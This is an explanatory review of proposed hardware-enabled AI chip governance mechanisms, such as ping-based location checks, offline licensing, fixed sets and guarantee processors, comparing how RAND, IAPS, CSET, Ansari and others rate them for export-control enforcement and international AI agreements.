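# How proposed AI chip governance mechanisms are assessed and compared

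## What are AI chip governance mechanisms, and what are they judged on?

AI chip governance mechanisms are security features, in an AI chip or the hardware attached to it, that enforce, or help enforce, rules on how people may use the chip. Researchers usually call them hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some report a chip's location, some produce a signed record of what it has been computing, and others keep it from working at full speed unless its owner holds a valid permission. AI chips are the specialised processors, many designed by the American company Nvidia, that developers use to train and run large AI models. Most of the mechanisms are still proposals, though the US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on AI chips.

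Hardware appeals to rule-makers because it is hard to copy. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that one party can keep a physical chip from another, while data and algorithms spread easily around the world. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. High-end AI chips for data centres also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them need not affect many other chips.

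### Why anyone wants rules in the chip

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers the controls and has the most control over chips before they are sold. After the sale, neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

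Chips can be smuggled at many points in ordinary trade, since a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The true figure could be very different, because researchers have to extrapolate from detected smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He placed the smuggling at "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

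Limits on AI development are hard to check too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical means of confirming them.

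The difficulty is worse between rival states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that major states will hesitate to restrain their own developers without good evidence that competitors are doing the same. Opening their data centres to each other would supply that evidence, but it could also reveal military and commercial secrets. A neutral inspector would solve that problem, but it may be hard to find one that all the major powers trust. The paper proposes using hardware to do the inspector's job. However, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes agreements that states could verify with existing equipment from those that would require major investment in new verification infrastructure.

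### What a phone already does

Most of these designs reuse security features that are already common in smartphones. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives the example of iPhones, whose chips already block the installation of unapproved applications.

When the phone switches on, secure boot checks the maker's cryptographic signature on the firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware. If the signature is wrong, the phone does not start. The check relies on a root of trust, a starting point that an attacker cannot rewrite, typically a key that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of the processor whose code and data even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. In remote attestation, the device sends a distant party a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. A bank, for example,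 can check this statement before it accepts a payment from the phone.

Ansari describes how Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already has versions of these features: keys fused into the chip at manufacture, secure boot, a trusted execution environment and remote attestation. Governance is still a harder problem than phone security, which mostly protects the owner from thieves and malicious software. A governance mechanism may have to resist the owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as they need. CNAS cautions that commercial chip security is not usually designed to stop a well-funded attacker with that kind of access.

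In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which was meant to protect communications but had a built-in back door for government agencies. It was not widely adopted because people feared for their privacy and worried that the technology had weaknesses. Anyone who proposes putting government rules into chips still has to address the comparison with Clipper.

### The designs

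Ping-based location verification uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it can be. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its own secret key. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the maximum distance, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows the area. The estimate is coarse, but CNAS notes that it could be enough to confirm that a chip is not in China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that regulators could use the results to decide where to send investigators.

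Under offline licensing, a chip needs a signed licence that is periodically renewed. A meter on the chip counts its use, for example in clock cycles, and when the licensed amount runs out, the chip loses most or all of its function. In a RAND version that Ansari describes, the chip's computing performance falls to 1% of normal. Intel already sells some processor features this way, under the name Intel On Demand.

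A fixed set lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a pre-approved group of chips. Training the largest models takes many thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so the owner of several small groups would struggle to combine them for that training. One version, developed from a BIS request for comment, would limit traffic with chips outside the group to less than one gigabyte per second.

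An embedded off-switch spreads the licence check across the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits among the chip's ordinary logic. Each circuit has an allowance that starts at zero, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the circuit halts the part of the computation it controls. Petrie prefers permission that expires to a remote "off" command because the command would not reliably reach a shielded chip with no internet connection.

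An attested workload report is a signed statement of how much computation a chip performed, whether the pattern looks like AI training or, more ambitiously, which data its user trained on. Ideally the chip takes the measurements inside a trusted execution environment, so that a regulator can confirm they are genuine without seeing the model. Even an accurate report covers only one chip, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report selectively. They want separate evidence of which chips took part in a training run.

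The guarantee processor is the most ambitious of the designs. It is a second processor, sealed in a protected enclosure with the AI chip, that monitors the data going in and out. Petrie and colleagues call the whole arrangement a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. They would use the processor to combine records from many chips into one claim, for instance that a model's training stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without disclosing the exact amount. The processor could also enforce rules. An attempt to break into the enclosure would erase the device's secret keys, so it could no longer sign anything.

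These six designs overlap and can be combined, which a table with a separate row for each can easily hide. Location checks and workload reports only supply information, while offline licensing, fixed sets and off-switches restrict what a chip can do. An embedded off-switch is a form of licensing with a much more redundant lock. A guarantee processor could run location checks, licences and limits on cluster size, so it is more a platform for the other designs than an alternative to them.

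### The alternative of going to look

All of these designs compete with sending a person to inspect the data centre, which needs no special chip. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now and identifies two weaknesses, that visits take many people and that nobody is watching between them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges inspection and ping-based verification the most feasible ways to locate chips.

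Inspectors also depend on what the owner lets them see. The Malaysian smuggler had chips in place for the visit. Huang told senators that Nvidia had looked into its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer, and that chips often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. The Korea Times quotes him as saying, "At some point, we got the impression they didn't want us to look at ..." Nvidia then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, though Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that the buyer smuggled chips.

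Inspection is still the right baseline for judging hardware mechanisms. It works on every chip already sold and does not slow chips down, so a hardware mechanism has to add enough to inspections to justify the trouble. Some hardware mechanisms also depend on inspection. CNAS suggests that chips on which tampering leaves visible traces could be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible, but someone has to examine the chips to see those traces.

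### The seven criteria

Studies choose and name their criteria differently. Seven considerations cover most of what they weigh:

- Robustness to tampering is how difficult and expensive it would be for someone with physical access to defeat the mechanism or falsify its reports.
- Performance overhead is the computing speed or working time that a legitimate user loses because the mechanism is there.
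- Added cost is the money it takes to develop, build and run the mechanism, including anything outside the chip, such as landmark servers.
- Privacy exposure is what other parties could learn about a user's models, data or activities, through the mechanism's normal working or through a leak.
- Trust assumptions are the people, companies, states and components that must behave honestly for the mechanism to work as claimed.
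- Retrofit feasibility is whether chips already made or sold can receive the mechanism, usually through a firmware or software update.
- Time to deployment is how long it would take to get from the present state of the design to enough working chips for the rule to matter.

Trust assumptions are probably the least familiar of these. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a state that suspects a rival of hiding a weakness in a security component during design, where later checks might miss it. One remedy they consider is to pass everything through two processors, one from each side, and lock the device if the outputs disagree. Each side then needs to trust only its own processor and the enclosure around both.

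Retrofitting and deployment time matter because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, every year of delay adds to the stock of chips that lack any mechanism. They therefore place special value on approaches that work on hardware already in use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes one such approach, offline licensing. The design works only if the chip already verifies its firmware and blocks a return to older versions that lack the restriction.

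All seven criteria describe a mechanism's burden or its practicality, and none measures how much good it would do. Robustness comes closest, since a mechanism that anyone can defeat does no good, but a mechanism can withstand every attack and still achieve nothing. The value of the fixed set, for example, depends on training needing fast links between chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. If such methods reach the largest models, the speed limit could remain intact on every chip and no longer prevent the training it was meant to prevent.

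A location check can likewise work as designed without reducing smuggling. A ping can show that a chip is not where it should be, but BIS then has to investigate. CSET's four criteria for location methods (verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability) come closer to measuring the quality of the evidence, but they don't measure its effect on smuggling either. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, told Tavenner that the added expense could deter some smugglers, but that exactly how much smuggling it would deter is unknowable.

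## How do studies of export-control enforcement rate the options?

In 2024, export-control researchers started with mechanisms that restrict what a chip can do. The two main studies of 2026 focus on where chips have gone and who has them. A method that only has to give investigators a lead can be useful despite weaknesses that would make a restriction on the chip ineffective, so the earlier and later ratings measure somewhat different things.

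### Locks for exported chips

The starting point is *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues that RAND, an American policy research organisation, published in January 2024. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions that could exempt products from export classifications 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. If a chip had a good enough mechanism, the US government might allow sales that it would otherwise block.

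The paper examines the policy objectives that offline licensing and the fixed set could support, the threats they might face, the routes an attacker might take and the protections that could counter each attack. This is closer to an engineer's threat analysis than to a scorecard. A designer can use it to decide what to protect, but comparing costs and benefits requires other evidence.

It makes sense to put policy objectives first, because fixed sets and offline licensing suit different ones. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, rebuilding.tech's proposal to expand controls only for less secure chips, matches fixed sets to preventing unauthorised training and offline licensing to restricting who may use a chip or where.

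If a smuggler moves an entire fixed set to China, the chips can still exchange data with one another at full speed, and the buyer can use them for any job that fits within the set. Under offline licensing, the same chips would stop working properly when their licences ran out, but only if the regulator knew not to renew them. The regulator therefore needs some way to learn that chips have moved or changed hands, such as a location check.

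RAND instead held a workshop in April 2024 and published the results in June 2025. Thirteen experts assessed four options in three activities that covered political as well as technical feasibility. They leaned towards narrow, simple designs.

Including politics was sensible because chipmakers may resist a mechanism that engineers can build, or foreign customers may refuse to buy it. But feasibility is a vague criterion. One expert may doubt that the circuit would work, while another may doubt that Congress would require it, and these problems need different remedies. Thirteen people can identify the main objections, but they are too few to reliably rank four options whose ratings differ only slightly.

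Simple designs are appealing because they give attackers fewer places to look for weaknesses and suspicious buyers fewer hidden functions to worry about. But a simple mechanism enforces only one rule, and if that rule changes, the chips may not be able to enforce the new one. Petrie and colleagues made the opposite choice with their guarantee processor, which can take on new rules but is a far more complicated device for users to accept.

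### What could start within a year

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), an IAPS guide for policymakers, considers only methods that could be in place in about a year. It compares them in words, by their cost, intrusiveness and enforcement value. It accepts methods that raise the cost of evasion, even if evasion remains possible.

That standard is reasonable for location checks if a smuggler has to spend money on every false location. It suits licensing less well, because someone who finds a way to remove the lock from one chip might be able to do the same cheaply to every chip of that model.

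Avellar says BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and expects a capacity gap to remain even if Congress grants the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027. Largely for this reason, the report favours methods that use existing technology, share the work with private companies and do not need many more officials. BIS could do the checking itself, require exporters to do it, or accredit independent auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet.

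For checking location, the report compares three methods:

- On-site inspections are effective, but they take so much labour that Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports.
- Video inspections need fewer resources. However, the owner can stage what the camera shows or use AI to generate a false feed.
- Delay-based checks, another name for ping-based location verification, give nearly real-time information at relatively low cost. They reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

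The gap for warehoused chips could be large in practice, given Huang's remark about chips left in boxes for months. Avellar suggests running delay-based checks routinely and following up any anomaly with a video call or a visit.

The other methods in the report check customers and their paperwork. Exporters could use specialised software to search corporate filings for hidden owners, which might expose a restricted buyer behind a shell company. This screens buyers before the sale but cannot monitor what happens afterwards. Exporters could also compare a customer's declared use of the chips with public records of its business. Cloud providers could run similar checks on their customers if the export rules were extended to cover cloud access.

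Neither of these checks needs anything from the chip, and they cover who uses or controls it, which location checks miss. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that could be running cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. A check of public records might distinguish them, but only if the intermediary's records revealed those ties.

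Avellar's menu omits offline licensing, probably because of how Avellar defines verification rather than because of the one-year limit. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), existing chips with the right security features could potentially support offline licensing within a year. But Avellar defines verification as obtaining information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls, and a licence check can stop a chip from working without telling anyone where it is. The omission is therefore not evidence that offline licensing would score badly on cost, intrusiveness or enforcement value.

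### Which methods can establish a location

The fullest comparison of methods for locating chips is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It uses four criteria. A method is verifiable if someone other than the chip's owner can confirm the result, accurate if the result is close enough to the truth to be useful, secure if the owner cannot easily falsify the result, and repeatable if the check can be run again as the chip ages or changes hands.

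Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method must meet all four criteria. The study applied this test to five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. It divided geolocation into three types, based on satellites, the networks a chip connects to, and pings. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation passed.

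Feldgoise said the other methods all fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy. The security criterion alone would therefore have produced the same shortlist, though the other three criteria could still exclude some future method.

An owner could easily cheat with the rejected methods. Posting a chip to an inspector shows that the owner still has access to it, but is weak evidence of where it is kept for the rest of the year. Inventory software runs in a data centre that the owner controls, and the owner may also control the network from which a topology-based method infers a location. Satellite positioning is precise, but IAPS found in its earlier comparison that delay-based checks would be much harder to falsify. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that GPS works poorly inside data centres.

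Even the two methods that passed have security problems. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that a company can show inspectors non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. Ping-based schemes depend on secret keys stored in the chips. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* points out that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. A smuggler could then put the key in another device in a permitted country and have that device answer the pings. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

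CSET's security criterion is thus a matter of degree, and applying it meant deciding how much weakness to tolerate. CSET judged video inspections too weak. Avellar recognises the same weakness but still includes them as one layer among several. The two studies differ mainly over what a method has to do. CSET looks for methods that a company could rely on to comply with the rules, whereas Avellar also accepts a cheap follow-up that might catch a careless smuggler.

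CSET then compared the two shortlisted methods, physical inspections and pings, on cost-effectiveness. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET also expects ping-based verification to scale better as the number of chips grows. It prefers a centralised ping-based system, with inspectors following up the leads.

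A drawback of assessing security first is that methods that fail on security are never compared on cost. Video calls might detect more diversions per dollar than physical inspections if they cost a small fraction of a visit and exposed even a modest share of diversions, but the two-stage procedure cannot show that.

CSET proposes that BIS let each responsible company choose its own method during a test period, rather than impose pings immediately. BIS could then keep that flexibility or mandate whatever worked best. Feldgoise said companies should be able to choose any method that meets all four criteria. Only two methods currently do, so the flexibility will be more useful if the industry develops others.

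### How accurate a ping has to be

Export enforcement usually requires location estimates accurate enough to tell one country from another. An IAPS design note, which draws on interviews with seven professors, gives a median location error of less than 100 kilometres, depending on how densely the landmark servers are spaced. Half of the estimates would be off by more than the median.

Whether 100 kilometres is good enough depends on the distance to the border. A landmark server 1,800 kilometres from the nearest part of China can show that a chip is not in China if the chip's reply arrives within 12 milliseconds, because light needs that long to travel the distance and back. A server in Kuala Lumpur would be roughly that far away. For a server in Hanoi, about 150 kilometres from the border, the limit would be 1 millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign its reply. A rule that works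 well in Malaysia could therefore produce many doubtful results in northern Vietnam.

These limits are proven, but the 100-kilometre figure is an estimate. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and seldom take a straight path. A system that allows for typical routes can narrow the location to a much smaller area than the physical limit does, but it then relies on assumptions about the network. Before accusing somebody of smuggling, a regulator would want to know whether the evidence is a proof or an estimate.

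The chip's owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip's location less certain, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen therefore cannot pass for one in Singapore unless a device in or near Singapore replies for it. Replies can also be slow because a network is congested or sends traffic by a long route. BIS would have to decide how many slow replies justify an investigation, and a strict rule would mean inspecting more data centres that had done nothing wrong.

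### What limits the value of a location check

CSET concludes that location verification would improve enforcement at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost. It also warns that these systems have significant shortcomings, which limit their net value and have received too little attention.

A ping may show where a chip is, but it cannot reveal a problem without a reliable record of where the chip is supposed to be. Each resale can introduce errors into that record. CSET wants a single entity to be responsible for knowing every chip's intended location and verifying it. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. IAPS similarly recommended combining location checks with a central chip registry.

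When a chip stops replying to the landmark servers, the ping system does not show why. A smuggler may have disconnected it from the internet, or it may be in a box, broken or out of service. A regulator could treat prolonged silence as suspicious, but would then need to investigate many harmless cases or require owners to explain each one. Checking the explanations would require physical inspections, so the ping system cannot entirely replace that more expensive method.

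The benefit also depends on how much smuggling BIS already detects. The bureau looks for it using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and overseas checks. Indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that the hidden share could be 50% or 90%. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if the share is 50%, and ten times if it is 90%. The larger the hidden share, the more smuggling investigators could uncover with a new source of leads.

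Feldgoise describes BIS's aim as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings so that fewer chips are diverted in future, which does not require catching every diverted chip. An imperfect check is therefore more useful than its success rate on a single chip would suggest, because a ring that diverts thousands of chips gives investigators thousands of chances to notice one. This does not hold if the trick that hides one chip hides all of them.

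O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could also benefit honest owners, who would be able to prove that their chips had not gone to restricted buyers. This could reduce the burden of complying with export rules. A study based only on the number of chips expected to be recovered would leave out this benefit.

### Which criteria the studies use

The studies sometimes discuss a consideration without making it a criterion. Avellar, for example, weighs the risk of faked video but does not list robustness separately. None of the four studies lists performance overhead as a criterion. This omission matters little for location checks, since an occasional ping should take almost none of a chip's time. It matters more for fixed sets, because an honest owner who needs to connect more chips than the limit allows could lose a lot of performance.

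The last column of the table shows which of the seven common considerations each study does not name as a criterion.

| Study | Raters | Options | Criteria used | Not named as criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulp and colleagues | Seven authors | Offline licensing and fixed sets | Policy objectives, threats, routes of attack, protections | Overhead, cost, privacy, trust assumptions, retrofit, time to deployment |
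| RAND workshop | 13 experts | Four options | Technical and political feasibility | All seven, except as parts of feasibility |
| Avellar | The report's authors | Checks on location, user and use | Deployment in about a year, cost, intrusiveness, enforcement value | Robustness, overhead, trust assumptions, retrofit |
| CSET | Three authors | Physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory tools, three types of geolocation | Verifiability, accuracy, security, repeatability, then cost-effectiveness | Overhead, privacy, retrofit, time to deployment, trust in anyone other than the chip's owner |

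## How do studies of wider regulation and international agreements rate them?

Export-control officials mostly want to know where chips have gone. A regulator enforcing the EU's AI Act, or a government that has agreed with a rival to limit training, may already know where the largest data centres are but needs to know what the chips inside them are doing. Studies of these wider rules therefore cover more kinds of mechanism and give more weight to what a developer can prove about its work.

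Ansari covers the most mechanisms, collecting 20 from the research literature. Seven monitor the use of computing power, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Several are outside the chip, including cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring and export controls.

### Four grades of readiness

Ansari gives each mechanism one of four feasibility grades. The grades are based on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a technology proven in use.

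- Currently deployable (levels 7 to 9) means that functional prototypes or production systems exist.
- Near-term (levels 4 to 6) means that the mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.
- Requires R&D (levels 2 and 3) means that the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
- Speculative (level 1) means that there is a concept but no clear way to build it.

Each grade reflects the most advanced publicly documented version of a mechanism. Where sources disagreed about how ready a mechanism was, Ansari took the more conservative view. Some mechanisms have two grades because their easy and secure versions are at different stages.

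Ansari grades on-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs, as requiring R&D, and this caution is sensible. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic between chips, but they are there for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Nobody has manufactured either of the more secure designs, the embedded off-switch and the guarantee processor, or tested them against physical attack.

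Part of the evidence for that grade comes from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, asked what technology governments would need to halt dangerous AI development. They use three grades. High means there are no technological hurdles, Medium means real-world use would take significant effort, and Low means there is not even a functional prototype and important aspects remain undefined.

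Barnett and colleagues rate periodic data-centre inspections High and monitoring through hardware-enabled mechanisms Low. Both ratings match Ansari's, but one paper relies on the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The two papers rate location tracking differently, mostly because they rate different versions of it. Barnett and colleagues give a Low grade to tracking that uses secure hardware features, such as the guarantee processor. Ansari calls tracking near-term if software measures the delay in a chip's replies, but gives versions built into tamper-resistant hardware the lower grade of "requires R&D". A legislator who wants to know whether location tracking is ready first needs to decide how determined a cheat it has to withstand.

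### Which mechanism suits which rule

A mechanism can be ready and still be wrong for the job. Ansari's second table therefore scores how well each one fits four situations:

- In domestic regulation, one government makes rules for companies within its borders.
- In a bilateral deal, two states make specific commitments to each other, for example to limit the size of training runs.
- Under a multilateral treaty, an international body has the authority to inspect all the member states.
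- In self-regulation, companies adopt measures voluntarily.

A double plus marks a strong fit, meaning that the mechanism meets a core need and suits the institutions involved. A single plus means that it applies with caveats, such as limited legal reach or weak resistance to cheating. A minus means that it is unsuitable or faces structural barriers. Here are three of the mechanisms, with their readiness grades alongside:

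| Mechanism | Readiness | Domestic | Bilateral | Treaty | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | + | + | ++ | − |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | + | + | ++ | − |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | + | + | ++ | − |

The three mechanisms have identical scores for fit, although one is available now and another has no working prototype. The second table alone gives readers no reason to choose between them. It also does not show that they do different jobs. A meter and a location check cannot replace each other, because the first detects that a developer has exceeded a training limit and the second detects that a chip has moved.

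Metering scores lower for domestic regulation than for a treaty, largely because a domestic regulator has easier options. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing, and they can check customers' identities, as banks do. Software can also classify workloads from power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari cautions that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on disguised workloads, but a regulator that suspects a disguise can demand documents and punish a company that lies.

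Cloud billing records don't work well between rival countries. The United States would have little reason to believe records from a Chinese state data centre, and China could not compel an American cloud company to hand over its records. The records also don't cover companies that run their own chips. A measurement signed by the chip would be much more useful in these cases, provided both sides trusted the chip.

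The self-regulation column is mostly minuses for a different reason. A company cannot redesign Nvidia's chips or make its competitors join a registry, although it can voluntarily restrict who uses its cloud service.

### The readiness gap

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are also the least mature. The paper's examples are on-chip metering, embedded off-switches, guarantee processors and proof-of-training.

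Proof-of-training checks how a developer trained a model. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and records which data it used. An inspector can later repeat part of the training from one snapshot and see whether the result matches the next snapshot. Existing schemes are not provably secure, and no production system can handle the largest training runs without prohibitive overhead. The inspector also needs somewhere to repeat the training without exposing the model. One proposal is to use a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

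Multiparty control is even less developed. Under it, a large training run could start only after every required government had approved it with a cryptographic signature, much as some nuclear launch procedures require two people. Ansari rates it a strong fit for treaties but grades it speculative. No prototype exists, and designers would still have to decide who signs and what happens when a government does not respond.

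A double plus in the treaty column therefore indicates a need for the mechanism more than a recommendation to install it. Ansari concludes that governments should fund the research but not write laws as though these mechanisms already existed. The work is somewhat urgent because the concentration of chipmaking that makes such rules practical may not last.

Physical inspection and a chip registry are exceptions to this gap. Inspection is a strong fit for a treaty and can be deployed now. A registry, which would record each chip from factory to disposal, is also a strong fit and needs only engineering work. Both are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check declared nuclear material against accounting records. IAEA inspectors have an advantage that chip inspectors would lack, because nuclear material is radioactive and border equipment can detect it.

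The inspections that are feasible now may also be weaker than a treaty needs, especially if a state is determined to cheat. Counting the chips in a declared data centre requires no new technology. Ansari also describes a stricter standard, from a 2026 paper on AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues. It calls for short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring to catch active deception. Brundage and colleagues say this standard is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

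Readiness levels also leave out politics. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. On-site inspection was already feasible, but grading it "currently deployable" would not have reflected any of these disputes.

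An agreement also needs a government or an international institution to employ its inspectors. AMC Insights (2026) studied past arms-control agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 95% of bilateral treaties. International institutions carried out inspections in 47.4% of multilateral treaties and 4.9% of bilateral ones. Two governments could start by sending their own staff, but a treaty with many members might first need to build a neutral organisation, which could delay inspections even though the inspectors' methods are ready.

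### What inspectors can replace

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) mainly argue that missing technology is less of an obstacle if governments are willing to open their data centres. They consider a scenario in which the United States and China check each other, with well-resourced state agencies trying to cheat. Most of the mechanisms they examine would need years of research, but they think physical access can often serve the same purpose in the meantime.

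The low-tech way to locate chips is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. The high-tech way is ping-based verification, which needs no visits and might reveal only a chip's general area, but fails if someone steals the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start inspections immediately, whereas ping-based verification probably needs better security first. Both approaches assume that inspectors know about every chip, so someone must also monitor the factories and the supply chain.

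It is harder to show that nobody is using the chips for a forbidden training run. One method is to account for the chips' time. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If inspectors confirm that permitted jobs used 7 million of those, 200,000 remain unexplained, which may be too few for a forbidden run. But if 100 data centres each had the same amount left over, the total would be 20 million chip-hours, equal to 10,000 chips working for almost three months. Scher and Thiergart worry about this kind of distributed training and conclude that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites.

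Inspectors could confirm what the permitted jobs were by repeating some of them in a data centre that both sides trust. Another possibility is to make the forbidden job impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to the outside. A group could still be used to answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but the slow connections would make it hard to exchange the much larger updates that training requires.

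Ansari rates a fixed set as speculative when it is built into the chip, but as near-term when outside equipment imposes the limits. Barnett and colleagues go further and give a High rating to restrictions at the level of the data centre, including limits on connections. If inspectors can examine the cables and keep watching them, the chip doesn't have to enforce the limit itself.

The limit would have to be strict. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered computers that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. At one byte per parameter, an update for a model with 10 billion parameters would be 10 gigabytes, or about 4.4 megabytes per second over 38 minutes. The export-control version of the fixed set would allow up to one gigabyte per second, more than 200 times as much. A group of chips writing 10,000 English words per second would send only about 0.06 megabytes per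 second, so a limit designed for text could obstruct training like INTELLECT-1's even though the export-control limit would not. Larger models would have to exchange more data, but better compression would help anyone trying to evade the limit.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a later design that similarly relies on access rather than new chips. The system would work with existing AI hardware and, in principle, off-the-shelf components. Confidential data would not leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. However, the system needs guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that the equipment is connected correctly.

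Inspection can also extend beyond machines. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to check developers: human audits, software records, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim. An employee might reveal a secret data centre that would not show up in reports from registered chips.

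Inspection requires access, which a military data centre might refuse. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement. Without that assumption, the claim that inspection can replace the technology is much less reassuring, because the states most worth checking may be the least willing to admit inspectors.

### Which agreements would still be checkable?

Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford rate agreements instead of mechanisms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they make four pessimistic assumptions and look for agreements that states could verify anyway:

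- Developers can train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing power can do.
- Intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

A verification plan that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. The assumptions rule out some shortcuts for inspectors, such as ignoring small data centres or reading the code that a military is running.

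Harack and colleagues then judge each type of agreement twice, once as if states implemented it today and once as if they had first made five years of serious effort. States could already verify that they were pooling resources for a shared goal, much as members of other international institutions do. They could also verify that they were sharing AI chips or knowledge about AI risks, if the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse.

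Rules about what data centres compute are rated "no" today and "yes" after five years. Detecting and responding to AI emergencies moves from "no" to "maybe". Rules on AI-enabled weapons rise only from "very limited" to "limited", because the weapons move around and armed forces are unlikely to want to show a rival how the weapons work.

The "no" for data centres fits Ansari's readiness gap, because the data-centre agreement is the one that needs proof of what chips have been doing. The change to "yes" is more optimistic and probably comes from rating whole systems. One system that Harack and colleagues describe combines narrow-purpose verification hardware, which states would install in data centres, with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can run confidential computations. One tool can make up for another's weaknesses, so the system does not depend on one perfect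 chip.

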